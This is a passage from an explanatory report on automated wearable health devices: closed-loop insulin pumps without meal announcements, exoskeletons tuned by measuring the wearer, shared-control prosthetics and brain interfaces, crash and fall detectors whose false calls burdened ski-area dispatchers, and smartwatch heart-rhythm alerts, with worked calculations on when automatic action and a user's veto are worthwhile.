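In January, CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) announced European approval of the feature it now sells as CamAPS Liberty. Whether it was the first depends on the definition. Two weeks later, the French company Diabeloop (2026) announced that European and US regulators had both cleared its DBLG2 software for use with optional meal announcements. It had sold versions with that option in Europe since early 2025. CamDiab said its algorithm was designed to run without meal boluses, while Diabeloop warned that glucose control may be worse when users skip the announcements.

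Liberty went on general sale in Germany, Austria and Switzerland on 1 September, after almost 1,200 selected people had used it since May, according to mylife Diabetes Care, whose pump it controls. Users switch it on in the existing app. mylife Diabetes Care's *CamAPS Liberty* says the feature is not for use in pregnancy or by children under 13, and reports that 83 percent of survey respondents recommended it. Only 41 of the 59 people who had finished four weeks replied, so the share among all 59 could be as low as 58 percent.

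The pump maker Insulet has started the EVOLVE trial in the United States for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D* reports that the trial will enrol up to 350 people at as many as 40 sites, and that Insulet plans to apply for clearance in 2027 and begin sales in 2028. Close Concerns suggests that Insulet chose type 2 first because patients who still make some insulin seem to face less risk from going without a mealtime dose. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier study of 24 people, participants' glucose was in range an average of 68 percent of the time on the final algorithm, with no severe lows or ketoacidosis. Insulet also wants to remove the clinician's work, so that nobody has to enter initial settings.

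US regulators have also cleared more conventional equipment. In October they cleared twiist for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. In its 13-week trial of 307 adults, time in range rose from 57 to 73 percent, with no severe low blood sugar. *6 Endocrinology Headlines You Missed in November 2026* (Livingston, 2026) reports that in November they cleared two tubeless devices, Tubeless Mobi and MiniMed Fit, for type 1 and type 2 diabetes. Tubeless pumps matter for acceptance, since about half of the CLEAR interviewees disliked a tube that caught on things or fell off.

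### Should people still announce meals?

People who reliably announce meals get better glucose control if they keep doing so. The benefit was about two hours more in range per day in the Vivera result, and 3 to 6 percentage points, or 45 to 85 minutes a day, in Diabeloop's studies. Diabeloop's data from everyday use need careful interpretation, because people choose which days to skip announcements and may eat less on those days. The company also found large differences between individuals, so some users could lose much more than the average of 3 points.

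Dropping meal announcements makes the most sense for people who already miss many of them. Suppose a hybrid system keeps someone's glucose in range 82 percent of the time if they announce every meal and 58 percent if they announce none, with proportional results in between. Suppose also that a fully closed loop achieves 74 percent however many meals they announce. The hybrid is better only if they announce more than two-thirds of their meals. A clinic should base the choice on the person's record over several months, because almost everyone intends to announce every meal, and the CLOuD participants kept up their boluses for two years before giving fewer.

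Announcing a meal late can also do harm. If someone remembers an hour after lunch and takes the full bolus, the algorithm may already have delivered insulin for the same food. A good bolus calculator subtracts the insulin still active, but an anxious user may bypass it. Not announcing meals may be safer as well as easier for someone who often forgets and then overcorrects.

Time in range doesn't measure the burden of managing diabetes. Someone who spends an hour less in range each day may gain evenings in which they hardly think about diabetes, and only they can judge whether that is worth it. They need to know about the long-term damage from higher glucose, though, which is easier to ignore than a calculation at every meal.

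If announcements were optional, users would not have to choose permanently between announcing every meal and announcing none. In the Vivera study, participants who announced meals when they felt like it reached 77 percent time in range, between the results for always announcing and never announcing. Diabetes Times' *CamAPS Liberty* describes that feature as a complement to a person's usual plan during stress, travel or busy periods. Diabeloop's users already do something similar, announcing no meals on about 9 percent of days. Another compromise is to simplify announcements. Users of the iLet pump only choose which of three sizes a meal is.

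Users who can switch modes can also be wrong about which one is on. Someone who wrongly believes that Liberty is on will eat without a bolus, and the hybrid algorithm will have to correct the rise in glucose afterward. The app reduces this risk by asking users to confirm the change and by showing a violet badge while Liberty is on. The badge helps only if people look at their phones before eating, and Liberty lets them give up that habit.

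People may also lose the habit of dosing. When the CLEAR participants returned to ordinary pumps, some forgot to bolus, and their glucose was more erratic for days or weeks. Most had gone only eight weeks without having to bolus. In the adult trial, researchers trained participants to use a bolus calculator for safety, according to *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*. People who use a fully closed loop for years will need that training again from time to time, because a broken phone or pump could suddenly leave them to manage their own doses.

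### What stays with the person

The most serious fault may be one the pump can't detect. If the tube comes out of the skin or insulin leaks, the motor can keep running and the software can record each dose as delivered. Glucose rises and the algorithm increases the dose, but none of the insulin reaches the body. In type 1 diabetes, this can cause ketoacidosis within hours. As with the watches that wrongly reported success, the only evidence comes from the system itself. The wearer has to suspect the tube when glucose stays high despite repeated doses, test for ketones, replace the tube and, if necessary, inject insulin separately.

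A continuous ketone sensor could provide independent evidence that insulin is missing. Lal and colleagues consider this promising but say researchers have not yet validated it for routine prevention.

Sensor faults can also cause dangerously low glucose. Suppose the sensor reads 180 when glucose is really 110, and the algorithm from the earlier example tries to lower it to 104. If the error persists, the doses will lower real glucose by 76, to 34, a medical emergency. Limits on dosing reduce this danger but can't remove it. A wearer who feels shaky while the screen shows 180 should check with a finger-prick test. When the sensor provides no readings at all, the algorithm has no current glucose data to base doses on, and Lal and colleagues note that this is worst during a rapid rise.

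Exercise requires planning because insulin from the past few hours keeps working while muscles use up glucose. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Hybrid closed loop HCL system YpsoPump mylife Loop* advises starting Ease Off at least 60 to 90 minutes before exercise. Ease Off may do nothing if the user waits until glucose is falling. Bradford Hospitals' *Factsheet Managing Hypos on CamAPS FX* (2022) explains that the algorithm may already have stopped the insulin by then, so the person needs carbohydrate instead. UCLH, a London hospital trust, tells users to check before activity whether the pump is delivering insulin or paused, and to carry fast-acting carbohydrate.

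Removing meal announcements may make these occasional tasks harder to remember. Lal and colleagues observe that people can forget to announce exercise because they exercise less often than they eat. They also warn that the extra work of announcing exercise could discourage people from doing it. Children also can't give 90 minutes' notice of unplanned exercise, such as running for a bus or joining a football game.

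During illness, the body may need more insulin than the algorithm will give. Cambridge University Hospitals suggests Boost, which gives about 35 percent more insulin, but recommends returning to manual control when ketones reach 1.5 millimoles per litre. The patient then has to calculate doses while feeling sick, so it is sensible for a relative to know the procedure too.

A couple of CLEAR interviewees resented being unable to switch off the urgent low alarm. The alarm is needed because once the pump has stopped insulin, it can only prevent a low by waking the wearer to eat or someone else to give them sugar. Experimental pumps that also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, could eventually prevent some of these lows themselves.

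The wearer can also stop the pump, but this gives less control than the halt button Mann wanted on a wearable computer, because insulin already under the skin keeps working for several hours. If glucose is already low, the wearer still needs sugar. If the pump stays off, someone with type 1 diabetes will need insulin from a pen or syringe before the last dose wears off.

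## Exoskeletons tuned by measurements of the wearer

An exoskeleton is a frame or garment with motors that push or pull on joints such as the ankle or hip. Engineers personalise this help through human-in-the-loop optimisation, in which instruments measure the wearer's body while software adjusts the machine until the measurements improve. The wearer only has to keep walking to provide this information and doesn't decide anything, although the name suggests otherwise.

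An exoskeleton's software has to search for the pattern of force that suits a particular wearer, because nobody knows it in advance. An insulin pump also adjusts itself to readings from the body, but it works towards a glucose target that somebody has chosen.

### Why a motor can make walking harder

In Harvard SEAS's *Can AI Make Wearable Technologies and Assistive Devices More Helpful?* (2026), the engineer Patrick Slade explains that a motor can make movement harder if it isn't coordinated with the person. For example, an ankle motor that pushes too early in the step works against the leg. The device also adds weight, which takes more energy to carry near the foot than at the waist.

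*Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026) measured this penalty in eight people walking with a hip exoskeleton. Compared with walking without the device, they used 13.1 percent more energy with the motors off and 9.1 percent less with the motors on. If walking without the device uses 100 units of energy, turning the motors on reduces use from about 113 units to 91, a saving of roughly 20 percent. For a buyer deciding whether the device is worth wearing, the relevant figure is the 9.1 percent saving over walking without it.

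### How the tuning works

A typical ankle exoskeleton has four settings for each step: the strongest torque (turning force), when it peaks, how long it takes to build up and how long it takes to fade. The software looks for the combination that minimises the energy cost of walking:

best settings = the settings s for which E(s) is lowest

A mask measures the wearer's breathing to estimate E. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, give a standard formula for the total energy rate in watts per kilogram:

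energy rate = (0.278 × oxygen used + 0.075 × carbon dioxide produced) ÷ body mass

A 70-kilogram person who uses 900 millilitres of oxygen and produces 750 millilitres of carbon dioxide per minute while walking has a metabolic rate of about 4.4 watts per kilogram. If the same person's rate is 1.5 when standing still, walking itself accounts for the other 2.9.

In a common laboratory version, the software picks eight combinations of settings around its current best estimate, and the person walks for two minutes with each. The software ranks the eight by how much energy the person used, moves its estimate towards the ones that used the least, and picks eight more around the new estimate. One round takes 16 minutes, and eight rounds take more than two hours.

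Breathing takes time to reflect how hard the muscles are working, so researchers who want an accurate figure usually have people walk for five or six minutes and average the last two or three. To save time during tuning, the software estimates from the first two minutes where the reading would settle, at some loss of accuracy.

These estimates are noisy. In the 2026 hip exoskeleton study, two measurements of the same people without the device differed by an average of 6.9 percent, not much less than the 9.1 percent energy saving. The saving is more believable because all eight people used less energy, but a search has to tell apart settings whose effects on energy use differ by much less.

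If two settings differ by 3 percent and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the worse setting will look better about one time in three. Measuring each setting four times would reduce this to one in five, but it would take 16 minutes instead of four and tire the walker more. Ranking the settings helps because one wildly wrong reading can't move the guess at the best setting far.

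Noise also makes the best setting look better than it is. If eight settings were equally good, the lowest of their eight readings would still be about 7 percent below the true value on average. For this reason, Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024), in *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction*, tell researchers to retest the chosen setting in a separate session instead of reporting the best result from the search.

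The wearer also changes during the search. People respond to a new pattern of force within seconds but may take hours to learn to use it well. Slade and Atkeson's group warn that if the person and the software pursue different goals and react at similar speeds, the settings can swing back and forth or end up at undesirable values. In experiments with treadmills that quickly enforced unusual links between speed and step rate, people settled into strange but consistent ways of walking.

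### From the treadmill to the pavement

Juanjuan Zhang, Steven Collins and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the landmark demonstration in 2017. Eleven people walked on a treadmill with an exoskeleton on one ankle while software tuned the four settings using measurements of their breathing. The tuned pattern cut energy use by about 24 percent compared with the same exoskeleton providing no torque, but this figure leaves out the extra energy needed to wear the device. In *Carnegie Mellon Develops Landmark Achievement in Walking Technology* (Kulick, 2017), Collins says that earlier devices had improved walking less than they should have. According to Slade and colleagues, optimisation made the same laboratory hardware four times as effective. However, the method needed a mask, a treadmill and a long session.

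A smartwatch could not simply replace the mask. Slade says that consumer wearables can misestimate energy use by 40 to 80 percent, partly because measurements at the wrist provide little information about how hard the legs are working. In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) used ankle movement instead. They trained a model on data from an earlier experiment in which ten people wearing breathing equipment walked with about 3,600 different patterns of assistance. The model compared two patterns and estimated the probability that the wearer used less energy with one than with the other.

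The model only had to identify which pattern made the wearer use less energy, not estimate the amount used. On a treadmill, it needed 30 seconds per pattern, so eight rounds took 32 minutes. In nine people, the result was about as good as tuning from breath measurements, which took four times as long.

Ten people then walked outdoors in a portable version for an hour, in short bursts. The software required 44 consecutive steps to evaluate an assistance pattern, and it ignored the first six while the person adjusted. In a separate test, people wearing the tuned device chose to walk 9 percent faster than in normal shoes and used 17 percent less energy to cover a given distance. The researchers equate the energy saving to taking off a 9-kilogram backpack.

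An untuned pattern based on averages gave roughly half the benefit. This suggests that personal tuning matters, but the comparison was somewhat unfair because the averages came from treadmill walking, and people benefited from stronger torque outdoors. The battery was only guaranteed to last half an hour. All ten participants were able-bodied and had at least eight hours of practice with powered ankle exoskeletons, so a new user may benefit less on the first day.

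Researchers have kept looking for substitutes for the mask. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026) describes systems that use muscle signals or a running simulation of the wearer's muscles. Each substitute needs checking against the real goal, because software will optimise whatever it measures. For instance, a model trained on healthy ankles might classify a stroke patient's protective limp as wasted effort.

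### Controllers trained in simulation

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, removed the tuning session. They built a virtual person with 208 muscles and a virtual hip exoskeleton, and trained both together by trial and error. Training rewarded reductions in muscle effort while the virtual person kept walking, running or climbing stairs without falling. The movement data came from one person, ten seconds per activity, and training took eight hours on a single graphics processor.

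The researchers then put the controller on a real exoskeleton without further tuning. In tests with eight people per activity, wearers used 24 percent less energy when walking, 13 percent less when running and 15 percent less when climbing stairs than they did without the device. Everyone saved energy in every activity.

These results were better than many researchers had thought possible. Slade and colleagues wrote in the same year that simulations were not yet accurate enough to predict how people respond to most robotic devices, mainly because the nervous system is hard to model. Luo's group showed that a simulation can be good enough for one device and three common activities. The 2026 hip exoskeleton, whose controller also came from simulation, produced a smaller saving, but the two machines differ too much to show which training method is better.

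Luo's controller reads the angle and speed of each thigh 100 times a second, so it responds to how the wearer moves. But without a tuning session, nothing measures whether the help has made walking easier, so the controller would keep using a pattern of assistance that suited someone badly. This did not happen to any of the able-bodied participants, but Luo and colleagues say the controller isn't directly applicable to people with impaired walking or an amputation.

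*Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation via Simulation-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, describes a way to tune an exoskeleton to stroke patients with far fewer measurements than a full search would need. The researchers alter recordings of healthy walking to imitate the effects of a stroke and train a controller on them. They then retrain only the last part of its neural network on a few samples from real patients.

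### Tuning by what the wearer prefers

Liu and colleagues tuned a 3.8-kilogram hip exoskeleton by asking wearers which settings they preferred. Five healthy people wore it on a treadmill and compared two settings at a time. If someone had no preference, the software counted one vote for each option. After 20 comparisons, the software had a recommendation for six settings. This took about 20 minutes per walking speed, including a short test at the end.

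In the final test, people chose the tuned pattern over a random one 90.7 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the software had clearly learned something about their preferences. But a random pattern is a weak baseline, and people chose it more often when it resembled the tuned one. A comparison with a good standard pattern would better show whether the 20 minutes were worthwhile.

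The preferred settings also reduced wearers' energy use by 14.5 to 15.4 percent compared with wearing the device switched off, and by 8.6 to 13.0 percent compared with wearing no device. Only two or three people took part in these measurements. The device was not also tuned to minimize the same people's energy use, so the study can't show how much of the possible saving they gave up by choosing the settings they liked.

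A wearer's preference combines balance, comfort and effort in one answer, so no one has to measure them separately. Slade and colleagues note that people are much more consistent when they compare two recent settings than when they score each one. But the wearer has to concentrate and answer, whereas tuning by measurement can run while they think about something else.

### When the most efficient setting is uncomfortable

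*Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (Janwani, Lerner and colleagues, 2026) describes software that measures both energy and comfort and looks for every setting that offers a reasonable trade-off, so neither has to be chosen over the other in advance. The figures below are invented to show the idea.

| Setting | Energy saved (%) | Comfort (1 to 5) |
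|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 |
| B | 15 | 4 |
| C | 13 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 5 |

B is a better choice than C for everyone because it saves more energy and is more comfortable. A, B and D, which mathematicians call the Pareto set, are each best for someone, depending on how much they value comfort. Janwani's software gives the goals a new random weighting each time it picks a setting to test, so that the search covers the whole range of trade-offs. A simpler method would fix the weighting at the start and return one setting.

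The researchers tried this on a real exoskeleton with three adjustable settings. In later trials, the software's ranking of the trade-offs largely matched what they measured in each person. The wearer could then change the settings to suit the situation. The researchers give the example of someone late for a meeting who would give up efficiency for speed.

For a healthy person walking to the shops, comfort should usually take priority, because saving energy is only useful if it makes the walk better. Prioritizing comfort may also save more energy in the long run. Someone who wears the device only one day in five because they find A unpleasant saves an average of 3.6 percent, compared with 15 percent for someone who wears B every day. Slade and colleagues likewise expect preference to be a good predictor of whether people adopt a device.

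Tuning a device to the wearer's preferences is harder when it has a medical purpose. The setting that best protects a painful knee may feel awkward, and a stroke patient may like a setting that does the work their weak leg needs to practise. Slade and colleagues suggest limiting the search to acceptable settings or adding the health goal to the calculation. Limits seem preferable, because a clinician can explain them and the patient can still choose within them. A health term hidden in a formula could make the device feel worse without the patient knowing why.

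Natividad and Yeow (2026), in *Human Centric Embodied Intelligence for Soft Wearable Robotics*, require that wearers can understand, shape, consent to and override the assistance. A device that minimises energy use without telling the wearer falls short even if it has an off switch, because the wearer did not help choose the goal. The problem would be worse at work. A warehouse might tune its exoskeletons to maximise lifts per hour, while its workers would bear any back strain. Workers should therefore have a say in what the software optimises, as well as in how the device fits.

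### Shared control in brain interfaces and artificial hands

A brain–computer interface has to infer what movement or command a person intends before it can help. With shared control, the person supplies the intention and software helps carry it out, as in a brain-controlled wheelchair that plans its own path. The software takes over if it replaces the person's goal with its own guess.

A keyboard described by Schirner and colleagues lets people choose among 28 symbols by brain signals alone. Because the signals are noisy, the software combines them with a language model's estimate of the next letter. This makes typing faster and more accurate, but it also favours common words.

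Suppose someone spelling an unusual name wants an X. One reading of the brain signal makes X four times as likely as E, but the language model gives E 20 times the probability of X. The combined odds are five to one for E, so the software types the wrong letter. If it takes more readings, each independent and equally strong, X overtakes E on the third, with odds of 64 to 20. The person can therefore overrule the software, but the letter takes three times as long. If the system stopped after one reading, some names would be impossible to write.

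In artificial hands, software can help with the details of a movement while the user decides its goal. University of Utah researchers tested this in *Shared human-machine control of an intelligent bionic hand improves grasping and decreases cognitive burden for transradial amputees* (2025). They added pressure and proximity sensors to a commercial prosthetic hand. Software moved each finger until it touched the object, while the user controlled the grasp through muscle signals from the forearm. The hand combined the software's and user's commands in a weighted sum, with weights that changed during the movement. Shared control made grips more secure and precise and took less mental effort.

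The researchers separate help from takeover by having the software position the fingers while the user directs the grasp. Success at picking things up only partly tests this separation, because a hand that grabbed every object within reach would also score well. A fuller test would include moments when the user reaches towards a cup and then decides to leave it, or wants to let go while the sensors still detect a firm grip.

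## Watches and phones that call for help unless the wearer cancels

Fall and crash detectors call for help unless the wearer vetoes the call, because someone who has hit their head on the bathroom floor may be unable to do anything. Someone using a bionic hand, by contrast, is awake and can pull it back from a cup. The veto works well if people who are fine notice the warning, but in the winter of 2022–23 many skiers missed it and their devices called for help they didn't need.

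### From a jolt to a phone call

The main sensor is an accelerometer, which measures how sharply the device speeds up, slows down or changes direction. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) describes SmartFall, an experimental app for an Android watch and phone. The app takes about 31 readings a second and passes them in overlapping four-second stretches to a neural network, which estimates the probability of a fall for each stretch. The app averages ten consecutive estimates and raises an alert if the average is above 0.5, so one odd movement is unlikely to set it off.

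Readings from a wrist sensor are easily mistaken for a fall. In the researchers' recordings, washing the hands produced peaks about as high as those from a fall. They also used the accelerometer in a phone worn on the hip, which hardly moves when people wash their hands. According to The Colorado Sun, Apple's Crash Detection combines an accelerometer, a gyroscope, GPS, a barometer and a microphone.

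When an Apple Watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and shows an alert with an "I'm OK" button and a slider for calling emergency services. Apple says that if the watch detects movement, it waits for the wearer to respond and does not call automatically. If the wearer has been still for about a minute, the watch starts a 30-second countdown with a louder alarm. It then calls emergency services, plays a recorded message and gives the wearer's location.

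The watch therefore needs a moving wearer's approval before it calls for help, but calls for a motionless wearer unless they veto it. This is sensible, because lying still suggests both that the wearer needs help and that they can't ask for it. It doesn't work when the wearer is moving but can't use the watch, for example because they are confused or have broken a wrist.

Apple's description mentions no such exemption for Crash Detection. The phone or watch shows an alert for 10 seconds, then starts a 30-second countdown with loud whoops and strong vibration, and then calls emergency services. Crash Detection is on by default, whereas Fall Detection turns on automatically only for users aged 55 and over. Apple asks people who don't cancel in time to stay on the line and tell a responder that they don't need help, which takes up a dispatcher's time as well as their own.

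### What a veto is worth

In the earlier example of Horvitz's rule, a wanted action was worth 10 and an unwanted one −30, so a system that couldn't ask should act only when the probability p that the action was wanted exceeded 0.75. A veto lowers that limit because the wearer stops some of the unwanted calls. If the wearer cancels an unwanted call with probability c, then:

value of calling = 10p − 30(1 − p)(1 − c)

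With c = 0.9, this comes to 13p − 3, and calling is worthwhile when p is above 0.23. With c = 0.2, it comes to 34p − 24, and calling is worthwhile only when p is above 0.71, so a veto that people rarely manage to use is little better than having no veto.

The formula leaves out needed calls that the wearer cancels, the nuisance of the warning itself and the harm done by the delay. Some people with a broken hip will press "I'm OK" because they don't want to bother anyone. If one needed call in ten is lost this way, the first term falls from 10p to 9p.

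Changing the value assigned to a needed call makes a much larger correction. An ambulance for an unconscious person is worth far more than a third of the harm of a false call, though a value of 10 may suit a calendar appointment. The table gives the lowest probability at which calling is worthwhile for three values of a needed call, with the harm of an unwanted call still set at 30.

| Value of a needed call | Wearer cancels 90% of unwanted calls | Wearer cancels 20% of unwanted calls |
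|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 71% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.3% |

When a life may be at stake, a device should therefore call on quite weak evidence, even if its veto is poor.

The veto still matters a great deal to whoever takes the calls. The fall detector in the earlier example gave 100 false alarms for every 9.5 real falls. About half the calls that go through are real if wearers cancel nine in ten of the false alarms, but only about 11 percent are real if they cancel two in ten.

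### Skiers who missed the warning

Apple introduced Crash Detection in September 2022, weeks before ski season. The Colorado Sun reported that dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, handled 71 automated calls from four ski areas in one weekend that December, none of which involved an emergency. Grand County was getting 20 to 30 such calls a day, Vail about 20, and Pitkin County 15 to 20. The sheriff of Cook County, Minnesota, told Fox Business that dispatchers there had received 155 false calls since 1 December (*Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*). MacRumors (2023) relayed similar complaints from New York and Pennsylvania.

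Software trained on driving can misclassify a skier's fall as a car crash because the skier stops abruptly. The skier then had about 20 seconds to cancel the call, but MacRumors reported that thick outerwear left some people unaware of the warning, and helmets probably made it harder to notice. As a result, c was low in the formula. The same problem weakened the next check, when dispatchers tried to call back. A skier with a phone deep in a pocket often didn't answer, and someone who has missed a loud alarm is likely to miss a ringtone too, so an unanswered call told the dispatcher very little about whether the skier was hurt.

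In Summit County, a deputy then had to ask the ski patrol to check the location. Pitkin County usually had only one or two operators on emergency calls, and they sometimes put existing callers on hold to answer a call from a phone on a ski slope. False calls burdened dispatchers, deputies, ski patrollers and anyone waiting with a real emergency, often without the skier knowing there had been a call.

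The choice rule's answer depends on whose harm it counts. Suppose that an unwanted call does 2 units of harm to the owner, through embarrassment, and 28 to the county. With c = 0.2 and a needed call worth 10, calling is worthwhile for the owner when p is above 0.14, but for everyone together only when p is above 0.71. Neither the owner nor the manufacturer has much reason to correct the difference unless the county complains. Trina Dummer, who ran Summit County's emergency centre, did complain, and also said that owners of such phones had some responsibility to understand them. That is fair to expect of people who ski every week, but a feature that is on by default will reach many people who have never heard of it.

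If a needed call does 1,000 units of good and a false one does 30 units of harm, answering the calls was worthwhile as long as at least one in 34 was real. Even at that rate, a weekend with no real emergencies in 71 calls would happen by chance about one time in eight. But Summit and Pitkin counties had both received many more calls, and neither director knew of a real emergency among those from the slopes. The value of 1,000 is also too high for a busy ski run, where other skiers can usually call for help, though it is more plausible for an empty road at night.

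Grand County's dispatchers adapted by often screening the calls and ringing back only if something else suggested trouble. Dummer warned that so many calls could desensitise her staff, which is how alarm fatigue begins. A dispatcher who ignored every automated call from a ski slope would almost always be right, but would also ignore the call from a skier lying unconscious among the trees, because it would sound like the rest.

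### What Apple changed

Apple said it had adjusted Crash Detection in two late-2022 updates, iOS 16.1.2 and watchOS 9.2, to reduce false calls. Summit County's sheriff told The Colorado Sun that an earlier update had made no difference to the number of calls. The county still received 185 automated calls between 13 and 22 January, although some of those devices may not have had the new software. Apple also sent four employees to watch the dispatchers for a day. By February, some resorts had put up signs asking skiers to update their devices or switch the feature off, according to Android Authority's *Apple's Crash Detection is flooding 911 dispatchers with false alarms* (2023). Dispatchers there said they very rarely had this problem with Android devices.

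A Summit County official told Cowboy State Daily in *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) that an earlier Apple Watch had caused similar calls in 2018, and that Apple seemed to have solved the problem by the following summer.

The time to cancel has since grown. MacRumors described a 10-second alert and a 10-second countdown in January 2023, while Apple's instructions in 2026 give 10 seconds and then 30. Suppose a skier has a one-in-five chance of noticing the alarm in any ten seconds. The chance of cancelling in time would then be 36 percent with twenty seconds and 59 percent with forty. The longer wait delays the call by 20 seconds for someone who is badly hurt, but that is usually short compared with the time an ambulance takes to arrive. The extra time does little for a skier who can't hear or feel the alarm.

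A skier who switches the feature off for the day avoids false calls, but loses its protection on the drive home if they forget to switch it back on. Truck drivers made the same mistake with automatic braking in Schmidt and Herrmann's example. A setting that expired at midnight would be safer. The phone could also check whether its owner kept moving down the slope after the jolt. The watch already does something similar after a fall, waiting if the wearer is moving.

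### Rescues beside the false calls

The same feature has also brought rescuers to real emergencies. In June 2026, firefighters in Eugene, Oregon, freed a driver from an overturned vehicle on a steep embankment after the driver's watch alerted 911, according to KLCC's *Smartwatch crash detection leads to rescue on steep embankment in South Eugene* (2026). Two weeks later, a crash notification from an iPhone brought rescuers to two people about 250 feet down a cliff in Washington State, according to KIRO 7's *Two stuck 250ft down Pierce County cliffside* (2026). A passing driver might not have seen either vehicle. In July, Heisler's *Apple Watch SOS Feature Helps Save A Man Who Was Knocked Unconscious* (2026) reported that a watch had helped responders reach a badly injured mountain biker.

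During the winter when dispatchers in Vail were getting about twenty automatic calls a day from the ski slopes, they also received simultaneous alerts from two iPhones whose owners had both been in a car crash. To a dispatcher, those two calls began just like the ones from the slopes.

Such stories show that the veto can work as intended, but not how often it does. Reporters write about rescues and dispatch centres count false calls, but nobody routinely counts the crashes that the device missed or the rescues that would have happened just as quickly without it. A fair estimate would require matching a region's ambulance records with the automated calls, including those people cancelled.

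### Alarms from older people at home

Button presses, like sudden movements, can be unreliable signals of an emergency. In *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*, Janovský, Maška and Hána (2024) counted 4,409 alarms over two years from 216 clients of a Czech alarm service, whose average age was 84. Clients pressed the button for 4,109 of these, and the device detected a suspected fall for the other 300. Only 732 alarms, or 16.6 percent, needed intervention. In 55.3 percent of cases the client had pressed the button by mistake, and another 11.5 percent were tests.

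The researchers did not report separately how the 300 detections ended, so this does not measure how well fall detection works. The service recorded 124 falls in all. Even if the sensor detected every one, at most 41 percent of its alerts were for a fall.

The 16.6 percent rate was manageable here because the centre received about six alarms a day from these clients, one of which needed help. The alarms also went to a monitoring centre rather than straight to an ambulance crew, so staff could filter out mistaken presses before they took up an ambulance, which the Colorado dispatchers had no equivalent way to do.

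### Using the wearer's answer to improve the detector

After a suspected fall, the SmartFall app asks, "Did you fall?" It stores the movement as a false alarm if the wearer taps "No", or as a real fall if they tap "Yes", in which case it also asks whether they need help. The wearer can also report a fall that the app missed. The researchers use these labelled examples to retrain the network.

The wearer usually knows whether they fell and can answer the device's question in a second, whereas a learning thermostat has to infer why someone turned its ring. The answer helps determine whether the device calls for help, and it also labels the sensor data for training. However, someone who falls and can't respond provides no label, so the training data will contain many stumbles and few of the falls that matter most unless somebody adds those afterwards.

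Yasmin and colleagues first trained the network on data from students who fell onto an air mattress and performed everyday activities in a laboratory. At home, it produced many false alarms, for instance when people went downstairs or lifted something heavy. After ten students had used it and answered its questions, the researchers retrained it and compared the two versions with eight people aged 60 to 92. The four with the original version averaged 15 to 21 false alarms a day, compared with two to four for those with the retrained version.

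That is a large improvement, although different people tried each version, and a group of four is small. The participants also wore the system for only three hours a day. At the same rate, someone wearing the retrained version for 14 hours a day would still get about 13 false alarms daily. People can tolerate that many during a study, but few would put up with them for a year.

The researchers could have reduced false alarms further, but the network would have missed more falls. It detected 93 percent of falls when they trained it only on the original data, the false alarms and the falls. When they added all the recorded hours in which nothing happened, 99 percent of its alerts were correct, but it detected only 54 percent of falls.

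### Does detecting falls reduce harm?

*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of fall detection in hospitals and care homes. The systems did not consistently reduce falls or injuries. One trial found 44 percent fewer injurious falls and another found 60 percent more, but both results were also consistent with no effect. One study did find a clear benefit of 1.6 fewer falls a month. The systems detected between 19 and 100 percent of events. Patients and staff mostly liked them, but frequent false alarms contributed to alarm fatigue among nurses.

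These results may not carry over to watches. Many of the hospital systems used pressure sensors in beds and chairs to warn a nurse that a patient was getting up, which might prevent a fall. A watch calls for help after a fall, so it can't be expected to reduce the number of falls. It could shorten the time someone lies on the floor, which a trial of watches at home should measure. Better detection can also make falls appear more common, because staff record some that they would otherwise miss.

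### Heart-rhythm alerts leave the decision to people

Many of the same watches check for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots in the heart and lead to a stroke. A light sensor on the back of the watch tracks the pulse. If the rhythm is irregular for long enough, the watch notifies the wearer, who can ignore the message, record an electrocardiogram (ECG) if the watch has this function, or see a doctor.

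It is right that nothing happens automatically, because the wearer is normally awake and has days to act rather than minutes. The usual treatment is a drug that reduces clotting but increases bleeding, so treating a false alarm could do harm. In the choice rule's terms, a wrong action is harmful, waiting does little harm, and a doctor can greatly improve the estimate of p before anyone acts.

The alert itself can still do harm. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* (Tran, Filippaios and colleagues, 2023) studied 85 people who had had a stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. For 14 days, they wore a watch running the researchers' own detection software, along with a medical ECG patch. Fifteen received alerts, and the patch found no atrial fibrillation in ten of them. One of the ten received 13 false alerts.

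Compared with people who had no alerts, those ten reported a decline in their physical health and in their confidence about managing symptoms. The decline was greater among the five who had more than two false alerts. Anxiety did not change significantly. With so few people, and no adjustment for other differences between them, the study can't establish that the alerts caused the decline. Almost a third of the false alerts came from other irregular heartbeats, which can themselves make a person feel unwell. The result is a good reason to measure well-being in larger trials.

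Better software can prevent many of these false alerts. When the researchers reanalysed the recordings with a neural network trained on far more data, false alerts fell from 35 to six, and the number of people affected fell from ten to two.

### How often the heart alerts are right

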